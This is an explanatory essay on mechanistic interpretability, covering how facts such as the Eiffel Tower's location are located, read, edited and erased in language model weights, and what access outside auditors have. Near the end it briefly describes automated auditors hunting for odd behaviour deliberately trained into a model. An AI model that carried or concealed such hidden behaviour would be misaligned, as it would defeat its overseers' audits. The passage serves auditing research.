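# Finding, Rewriting and Erasing What a Neural Network Has Stored

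## What a neural network stores and who can reach it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network predicts its training examples well. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large amounts of text, and they learn much of the information in it by learning to predict it. A trained model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact by hand.

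Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside such a network produce a given behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a fact, and some then change those parts. Does this give a person outside the system control over what it has stored, as anyone with the right permissions can read, overwrite and delete the contents of a computer's memory?

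*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) applied a computed change to the weights of several layers in Gemma-2-2B, a small model whose weights Google has published, to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. After the change, "Rome" became the model's most likely next word on the test prompt. But one answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the edit replaced the old fact and changed nothing else. The model might still store Paris as the tower's location, a differently worded question might bring that answer back, and the model might now place the Louvre in Rome too.

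### How a transformer gets from the tower to the city

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of layers stacked one after another, and each layer reads the running vectors and adds something to them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at token position $i$ and layer $l$ as

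$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP layer adds. Since the layers only ever add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of all the contributions along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count this among the reasons why transformers lend themselves to reverse-engineering: a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to "Paris". (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, so in practice the accounting is approximate.)

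Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. The model must produce a city at the last word of the prompt, "of", but the tower's name appears several tokens earlier, so heads have to carry the information to that position. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them.

MLP layers process every token position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The key measures how well the incoming vector $x$ matches some pattern. The value is what the neuron writes into the residual stream when there is a match. Added up over all neurons, the layer's output is

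$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. In a cartoon version, one neuron's key might match the running vector at "Tower" with strength 3, and its value might push the prediction towards "Paris". The layer would then add three times that value. At most other words the match would be zero or negative and the neuron would add nothing.

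Real networks are more complicated than this simplified picture. Many newer models use a variant of this formula with an extra matrix, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

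After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it could produce next.

The keys and values in the formula are weights, which stay the same whatever text comes in. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, has 1.5 billion weights. The match of strength 3 is an activation, a temporary number that the network computes while processing one input and then discards. Changing an activation affects only one run, while changing a weight affects every later run, so lasting knowledge has to be stored in the weights.

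### Several things that people call memory

People use the word "memory" for quite different things when they talk about language models. Three of them live in the weights.

A factual association is a stored link between a subject, a relation and an object (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A model that has one can give the answer when the question is worded in many different ways. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. A model might recite a guidebook's sentence about the tower when given its first few words, yet fail when asked for the same information in another way. Which of the two matters depends on who wants the material removed. Seth Neel, a computer scientist interviewed for Axios' *Machine forgetting*, suggested that stopping word-for-word reproduction may be enough in a copyright dispute. Dangerous or private information could require complete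 removal, according to the same article.

The weights also store skills, such as comparing two numbers or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. These skills are procedures, so they have no single object that an editor could swap for another, the way Rome can replace Paris in a stored fact.

A language model also uses the text in its current context, which is separate from its weights. This text includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the surrounding software has added. If one of those documents contains a report that engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may well answer "Rome" even though its weights haven't changed. If the document is removed, the next run starts without it.

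Information can also be stored in files outside the network. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, often keeps notes in files or a database for use in later sessions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists logs, prompts, document stores and traces of agents' tool calls among the things an investigator can hold without the weights or the training data. The typical holder is a company that deploys another firm's model. If an agent has noted that the tower is in Rome, the company running the agent can search for the line, read it, correct or delete it, and then check that it is gone. Backups and stray copies may cause trouble, as they do with any record, but nobody has to understand a neural network to deal with them. If somebody later trains the model on those notes, however, their content can enter the weights,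 and deleting the file will no longer remove it.

The difficulty is therefore with the weights. Axios contrasts them with computer storage, where information is easy to delete because it is stored as a copy. In the same article, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put the contrast more strongly, saying of a model, "It isn't a repository where all the facts are cataloged."

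### Four levels of access

What people can do about a network's weights depends on how much access they have to them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access with terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model and includes the freedom to fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" differently, for access to the logs and files around a model but not to its internals. For questions about stored knowledge, it is easier to sort access by what a person can do.

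| Access | What it allows with the Eiffel Tower fact | Outsider and a closed model | Outsider and an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask where the tower is, in any number of wordings | Yes | Yes |
| Reading activations | Follow the computation from "Tower" to "Paris" | Usually no | Yes |
| Changing weights | Rewrite the fact or try to remove it | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one | Yes, in their own copy |
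| Controlling training | Decide whether the model ever meets the fact | No | Only for a network they train themselves |

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an auditor who has only the outputs to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor who has the weights to someone who may also inspect every part of it. An auditor with the weights has strictly more access, because they can also run the model to get its outputs.

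Fine-tuning services give an intermediate level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions one for GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on Microsoft's Azure platform. The customer supplies examples, the service changes the weights, and the customer sees only how the altered model behaves. That might teach a model to answer "Rome". But a method such as ROME, which rewrites one fact by applying a formula to one layer, requires inspecting and choosing the particular weights that change, and the service allows neither.

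Outside evaluators of closed models have mostly had little more access than an ordinary customer. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that voluntary audits had, as far as was publicly known, involved black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still describe evaluators as often limited to seeing the model's outputs, sometimes with its written-out reasoning. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to do their work. Casper and colleagues describe a possible technical compromise in which outsiders could run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. This would allow both interpretability work and fine-tuning.

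The closest recent arrangement, though of a different kind, is the "employee-like access" that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the restriction more mildly, as a right to redact certain architecture details from what METR publishes. Either way, the public learns less than METR does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

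With an open-weight model, an outsider has every kind of access up to and including the ability to change weights. Experiments on rewriting knowledge therefore use models such as GPT-2 XL and Gemma-2-2B, and applying their results to the largest closed models requires an extra inference. The outsider can also change only their own copy, so someone who removes Paris from a downloaded Gemma leaves it in every other copy. The developer still controls training. Even the "outside-the-box" access that Casper and colleagues recommend, which covers training data, code and documentation, would only let an auditor know what went into a model.

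### What control would require

Suppose a database holds the row "Eiffel Tower, city, Paris". The row has an address, so a user can find it and read it, or replace "Paris" with "Rome". Every program that consults the row afterward gets "Rome". The user can also erase the row beyond recovery by overwriting its storage, whereas an ordinary delete command often just marks the space as free. None of these operations changes the row for the Louvre.

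Applied to the weights of a network, these properties become five conditions: location, reading, replacement, erasure and selectivity. If all five hold, someone who has reverse-engineered a network and can write to its weights controls what it stores, much as a database administrator controls a table. Experiments could show that any of these conditions does not hold.

1. A fact has an identifiable place. Some limited set of weights holds the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and a researcher can find it, for instance by causal tracing, which damages an input and then restores single activations to see which of them bring the right answer back. The premise fails if altering the named weights leaves the answer intact, or if altering quite different weights works just as well. It also fails if the "place" turns out to cover much of the network.
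2. Someone can read the content there. An investigator who did not know where the tower stands could examine the right weights and come away with "Paris". The premise fails if the method works only for people who already have the answer to look for, or if it extracts information that the model itself never uses.
3. Changing the content replaces the fact. The edited model puts the tower in Rome when the question is reworded, when it runs in the other direction ("Which famous tower stands in Rome?") and when the answer has to follow from the location, as with the country the tower is in. If Paris comes back in any of these, the edit has added a response to certain prompts and left the old fact at work elsewhere.
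4. Deleting the content leaves nothing recoverable. This is the aim of unlearning, which tries to make a trained network lose chosen knowledge without training it again from the beginning. Suppression, where the knowledge stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output, does not meet the condition. The premise fails if someone gets Paris back by a cleverer prompt, by inspecting activations, or by a relearning test: brief retraining on related material, after which the fact returns faster than the model could have learned it anew.
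5. Nothing else changes. CounterFact, the collection of test edits that Friedman and Song used, includes "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects with the same relation and object, which here means other things in Paris. The premise fails if those drift to Rome too, or if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

The premises can fail separately. An edited model might answer "Rome" to every question anyone thinks of asking while Paris remains recoverable from its weights, so that replacement looks complete but erasure has failed. Erasure is also hard to establish by asking questions. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A person may also have some control without location or reading, since fine-tuning can change an answer even when nobody knows where the fact was stored. It matters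 more to the argument that location and reading could both hold and replacement still fail. Barez and colleagues warn that finding an internal mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not automatically make the behaviour controllable.

The fifth condition, selectivity, needs careful wording. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the same example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and one of its rating questions is whether a passage written by an edited model agrees with the old facts. A passage that keeps the tower's year of completion agrees with them, but one that puts the tower in Rome contradicts the old fact that it stands in France, even though anyone who asks for the move presumably wants that fact to change too. Selectivity has to mean that nothing changes except what follows from the new fact, and people can disagree about how much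 follows. The Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, should clearly stay in Paris, but it is unclear whether it should still be near the tower.

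## Whether a stored fact has a location

To control a stored fact, researchers first need it to have a location in the weights that they can find. They have several methods for finding one, but the methods don't all identify the same thing, so "the fact is in layer 17" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a fact is located at a layer can mean that someone can decode it from the activations there. Suppose a researcher records the activations at layer 17 while a model reads about many landmarks, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to name each landmark's city from them. If the probe also works on landmarks outside its training set, layer 17 carries information about cities. But the model might never use that information, and a probe might work just as well at ten other layers.

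It can also mean that the model uses something at layer 17 to produce the answer. A probe can't show this, so the researcher has to intervene in the model, for instance by disabling a component or replacing its activation with one from another run, and then check whether "Paris" becomes less likely.

It can also mean that changing the weights of layer 17 changes the answer. This implies neither of the other two meanings, since the change could introduce a new influence towards "Rome" at a layer that had no part in producing "Paris".

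A claim that a fact is stored in a particular place also depends on the size of the parts and how many the researcher may pick. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 MLP layers, and the output matrix of one such layer contains about ten million weights. Saying that a fact is "in the MLP of layer 17" is therefore much less precise than giving a database address.

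### Keys, values and single neurons

The best-known argument that a stored fact has a location comes from the formula for an MLP layer, in which each neuron has a key and a value. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) proposed interpreting the whole layer as a memory made of these pairs, and recent work such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still relies on that interpretation.

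The formula doesn't show whether the pairs hold anything meaningful, so Geva, Schuster and colleagues collected the training texts that matched individual keys most strongly. People could usually recognise a pattern in each key's texts, which shared wording in the lower layers and more often a topic in the upper ones. The researchers also converted the values into probabilities for the next token. These tended to favour tokens that plausibly follow the key's pattern, especially in the upper layers.

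The gated variant of the formula, which many newer models use, complicates the picture slightly. As *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) sets out, three vectors define each neuron there instead of two. Two of them, $g_j$ and $u_j$, read the incoming vector $x$, and the neuron's activation $H_j$ is the product

$$H_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

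The third vector is the value. Since $u_j \cdot x$ can be negative while the gate is open, the same neuron can push the prediction towards "Paris" on one input and away from it on another.

If a value can favour "Paris", a handful of neurons may hold the fact about the tower. Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They raised neurons' activations from zero to their normal level in small steps, and scored each neuron by adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded to it at each step. They called the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of a fact its "knowledge neurons". Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

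Later work has weakened the idea that these neurons are where a fact is stored. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) used the same technique to find neurons for grammatical patterns, which aren't facts in the ordinary sense. Changing the neurons also usually shifted the probabilities of the answers without changing which one was most likely. Other researchers found that two wordings of the same fact can lead to different neurons, which limits how useful the neurons are for editing it.

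Meng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by dropping the assumption that one neuron holds one item. Meng and colleagues treat the output matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a linear associative memory. A key is now the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and the value is the vector that $W$ produces from this pattern. In the simplest possible case the layer stores two facts, and their keys are perpendicular and have length one. The matrix is then

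$$W = v_1 k_1^{T} + v_2 k_2^{T}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ returns $v_1$, because the second term contributes nothing. A typical entry of $W$ is the sum of one number from each fact, so setting it to zero would damage both. But subtracting $v_1 k_1^{T}$ from $W$ would remove the first fact and leave the second untouched. A fact can therefore have an exact location in this kind of memory even though no individual weights belong to it alone. In a real network the keys overlap, so removing one fact disturbs the others to some degree.

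### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which layers to treat this way. The method runs the same prompt three times to test where a model uses information about a subject.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" as usual, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Eiffel Tower". The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors. The model has now lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt mentions, so "Paris" becomes less likely.
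3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but resets one activation, at one layer and one token position, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point by itself.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ its probability when the researcher has restored the activation $h$. The total effect of the damage and the indirect effect of the activation are

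$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, and restoring one activation at "Tower" raises it to 30%. The total effect is then 55 percentage points, and this activation's indirect effect is 25 points. Most other activations would have an indirect effect near zero.

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. This peak, a third of the way through the network, was the new finding. Activations at the last token of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the answer has to be there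 by then.

They then split the effect by component. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored individual activations while holding all the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. A clean signal from a low layer therefore helps only if later MLP layers process it, and by the higher layers that processing has already happened. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern.

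Meng and colleagues inferred from this that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. This does narrow the search, but "located" would overstate the result. The 6.6-point figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers at once, because restoring single layers had very little effect. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, the fact's location is a range of layers, none of them special.

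The test's design also limits what it can find. The noise damages only the subject, so the test reveals little about the parts of the network that process "is located in the city of". Because the test resets activations, a large effect shows only that the clean signal at that point is enough to recover much of the answer. The weights at that layer may not hold the fact, since an activation at layer 15 includes everything the earlier layers have added.

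### Recall in several stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) instead blocked attention from one token position to another at chosen layers and measured how much worse the prediction became. They describe recall as happening in several steps. Early MLP layers first add many attributes of the subject to the running vector at the subject's last token. For the tower, these might include Paris, France and iron. Information about the relation, here "located in the city of", travels to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Tower".

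This fits fairly well with the results of causal tracing, including the early peak at the subject and the later role of attention. But the attention heads that pick out the attribute often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Part of the association would then sit outside the MLP layers, and changing only those layers would leave it intact.

On this account, a probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. A probe at "Tower" could find iron as easily as Paris, although the prompt requires only a city and iron plays no part in the answer.

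Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the whole set of connected attention heads and MLP layers through which a model produces a given fact. These circuits typically span many layers. If a circuit is the right unit, the fact isn't located in any single layer, even though disabling one may well stop the model from producing it.

### When other parts take over

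Disabling one component of a language model may not remove a behavior, because the model seems to have many other ways to produce it. Wang and colleagues gave an early example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and identified 26 attention heads involved, some of which copy the right name to the end of the prompt. When they disabled those copying heads, other heads that had contributed little before took over part of the work. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a whole attention layer, another layer compensated for part of the loss.

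When part of a neural network is disabled, other parts can sometimes compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes negative results hard to interpret. If a model still answers "Paris" after someone disables a layer, that layer may have had nothing to do with the fact, or it may normally produce the answer and another part of the model took over.

The problem is especially relevant to mixture-of-experts models, a design that many of the most capable language models have adopted. In these models, each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two such models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each has roughly 6,000 experts, with 128 in each layer, and each layer uses eight of them for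 any token.

Their method relies on models often answering the same question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, they compared the experts that the model used in the two cases and kept those that were reliably more active when the answer was right. They left out the first and last layers and any expert that was highly active across many questions, to avoid picking parts that help with questions in general. This left at most 25 experts per question, which they disabled before asking the question again.

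| Experts disabled | Right answers that turned wrong, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers that turned wrong, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the most informative control. Experts that matter for one question hardly matter for another, so the method seems to find something specific to the fact. This is better evidence that the fact has a location than a drop in accuracy alone.

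With the experts disabled, GLM-4.5-Air still gave about half of its right answers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B nearly two thirds. The model lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions in GLM-4.5-Air and 38 of 325 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling experts also turned a wrong answer into a right one in 3.9% of cases in GLM-4.5-Air and 3.4% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reach an answer by another path when its usual one is blocked. If so, some of the surviving right answers may also have come by another path, in which case the experts that the method identified mattered more than the table suggests.

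The experts for a given fact were also scattered across the layers, with only a slight concentration in the later middle layers of GLM-4.5-Air. The method works only on facts that a model gets wrong in some languages. When the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, disabling the identified experts was much less effective. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the model holds such facts more robustly. If so, a well-known fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, would be harder to locate than an obscure one that the model half remembers, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to control a model's knowledge.

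Twenty experts out of 6,000 is also a less precise location than it sounds. About 95% of GLM-4.5-Air's 106 billion weights are in its mixture-of-experts blocks, so each expert has roughly 17 million weights and a set of twenty has roughly 350 million. Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained networks on artificial facts, estimated that a network can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the 20 bits needed to pick one city out of a million would fit in about ten weights, so the twenty experts must do much more than store one fact. Bandarkar and colleagues say that their method finds experts needed to retrieve a fact but doesn't establish whether those experts store it or support some other step. Making the identified experts more active in the languages where the model had failed did not help.

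### A fact supplied in parts

A fact is hardest to locate when many components each supply part of it, and there is now good evidence that this is common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them.

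One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but the neuron isn't specific to either fact. Switching it off to make the model forget the tool would probably also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel's author.

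Other recent work also supports searching at the level of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are trained separately to split activations into simpler pieces. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that short descriptions of neurons can help predict their behaviour. Their co-author Nick Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times, compared with the 1.7% of the model's neurons that he had interpreted in 2023. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. This matters a lot for a fact spread over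 many neurons, because finding nine tenths of them may still leave enough of the fact in place for the model to recall it.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe how such contributions combine. Several separate mechanisms each push the prediction somewhat towards the right answer, though none may be enough alone. In the tower example, some components respond to the subject and make "Paris", "France" and other related words more likely. Others respond to "the city of" and make "Paris", "Rome", "London" and every other city more likely. "Paris" is the only word that both groups make more likely, so the model predicts it.

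A toy example shows how this complicates the idea of an address. Suppose ten components each add one point to the score of "Paris", while its closest rival, "Lyon", has 6.5 points from elsewhere. The model answers "Paris" by 10 to 6.5. Disabling any one, two or three components doesn't change the answer. Disabling any four leaves "Paris" with 6 points, so the answer changes to "Lyon", and there are 210 such groups of four. If a researcher instead starts with all ten disabled and switches them back on, it takes seven to recover "Paris". A removal test therefore identifies groups of four and a restoration test groups of seven, and both results are correct. Self-repair would make the results even harder to interpret, because the remaining components might then add more than one point each.

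Researchers can still answer narrower versions of the question "Where does the model store it?" here. They can list each component's share of the contribution. Every share is a tenth in the toy example, but in a real network some would be much larger than others. They can also ask how small a group of components has to be before disabling it stops mattering, and compare it with random groups of the same size, as Bandarkar and colleagues did.

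Researchers can also ask which contributions are specific to the fact. The components that favour cities in general would do the same for a question about the Louvre or the Colosseum, so it seems reasonable to leave them out, but this is a choice, since the model may need them to answer. Bandarkar and colleagues made the same choice when they excluded widely used experts. Causal tracing builds in something similar, since its noise affects only the subject.

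An edit can work in a part of the network that had no role in storing the fact. In the toy example, an editor could add five points to "Lyon" in a component that had contributed nothing to either city. The model would then answer "Lyon" by 11.5 to 10, with all ten contributions to "Paris" still intact.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tested which layers are best for teaching a model facts. They kept the original weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and trained small additions to them, either in all layers or only in an early, middle or late stretch. Additions to all layers worked best, with the model correctly answering 89.6% of direct and reworded questions about the new facts and 82.0% of questions that went beyond the form of the training examples. Among the restricted versions, the late layers did best and the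 early layers did poorly. This pattern largely held when all versions had about the same number of trainable weights.

By contrast, the early peak in causal tracing was about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL's layers. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of change, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But comparisons within the same model have also found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

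## Whether stored content can be read from the network

Methods for locating a fact, such as causal tracing, require the researcher to know the answer in advance, because they measure how likely a chosen answer like "Paris" becomes. Reading a network is more demanding, since it means learning what the network has stored by examining its activations or weights, without relying on its answers.

A model's answers can leave out facts that it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models factual questions and collected many right and wrong answers to each. They trained a small classifier to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was right, and compared its scores with the probabilities the model gave to the answers. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the probabilities did, by an average of 40% in relative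 terms. For some questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts.

In that experiment the researchers supplied the candidate answers, so they were checking for facts they already had in mind. Listing everything a network has stored is much harder. An auditor worried about one particular nerve agent can check for it, but would need such a list to find out which dangerous recipes a model has learned.

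### Probes

The simplest tool for checking whether stored content can be read from a network is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. A probe that predicts which city a landmark is in learns a vector $w_c$ for each city $c$. Given a landmark's activation $h$, it returns the city with the highest score $w_c \cdot h$, so it cannot return a city that the researcher left out of the labels.

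Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations on their names. The prompts didn't contain the coordinates, so the information had to come from the model's weights or from clues in the names. (A French-sounding name is decent evidence that a place is in France.)

A probe also has its own weights and may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word an arbitrary label and tested whether a probe could learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence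 length, but the researchers found only what they had thought to look for.

A network can store a fact that a probe fails to find. In their *Physics of Language Models* work on storing and extracting knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could recite it, so their weights held the information, but they mostly failed to answer questions about it, and probes found little at the person's name. When the biographies came in several wordings, probes could read the person's details at the name.

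### Reading an activation as words

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A language model turns its final vector into scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies this last step early, to an activation $h_l$ from a middle layer $l$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_l))$$

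Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability at layer 30 of 48, the prediction is largely settled by then. But the lens relies on a direction having the same meaning at layer 30 as at the last layer. This often isn't true in early layers, and the lens then returns gibberish.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. They work out how a tiny change to an activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at that position and every later one, $t'$. They then average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

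$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

Suppose the later layers usually turn a push to the north into a push to the east, and "Paris" lies to the east. If the activation at layer 15 points north, the logit lens misses "Paris" because it doesn't account for the turn. The Jacobian lens applies the turn first, so it can detect "Paris". Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt, leaving a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

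In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" while the model was counting to five. When the model read a raw protein sequence, the lens returned the protein's biological function. The sequence doesn't state the function, so this comes close to reading stored knowledge. But the lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token. It also returns words without showing how they are related. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", it could plausibly return "Paris", "France" and "iron", but the list wouldn't show which words describe the tower's location and which describe its material.

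### Reading an activation as sentences

A sentence can express a relation, and Anthropic researchers have trained models to describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

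$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that omits something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

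The training objective doesn't reward truth, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they get general topics right about 64% of the time but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. This is a serious weakness for reading stored facts, which are specific. Both copies also start with the original model's knowledge. If the verbaliser writes that a text mentions the Eiffel Tower in Paris, "Paris" may have come from the verbaliser's own weights. The reconstructor could also supply Paris from the tower's name, so a good reconstruction wouldn't show whether the activation contained the city.

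Still, the descriptions can reveal something an investigator wasn't told. In one test, automated auditors looked for the cause of odd behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors given the descriptions but no training data found it in 12% of runs, The Decoder reports. Auditors that could only talk to the model, or that used sparse autoencoders, almost never found it.

### Superposition and single neurons

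Researchers normally use these tools on activations, which contain only what the current input has brought up. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower won't show what a model stores about Angkor Wat. Reading the weights would avoid this limit, and neurons are an obvious place to start, since each neuron's keys and value stay fixed after training. But if superposition is common, a single neuron may have no meaning a person could read.

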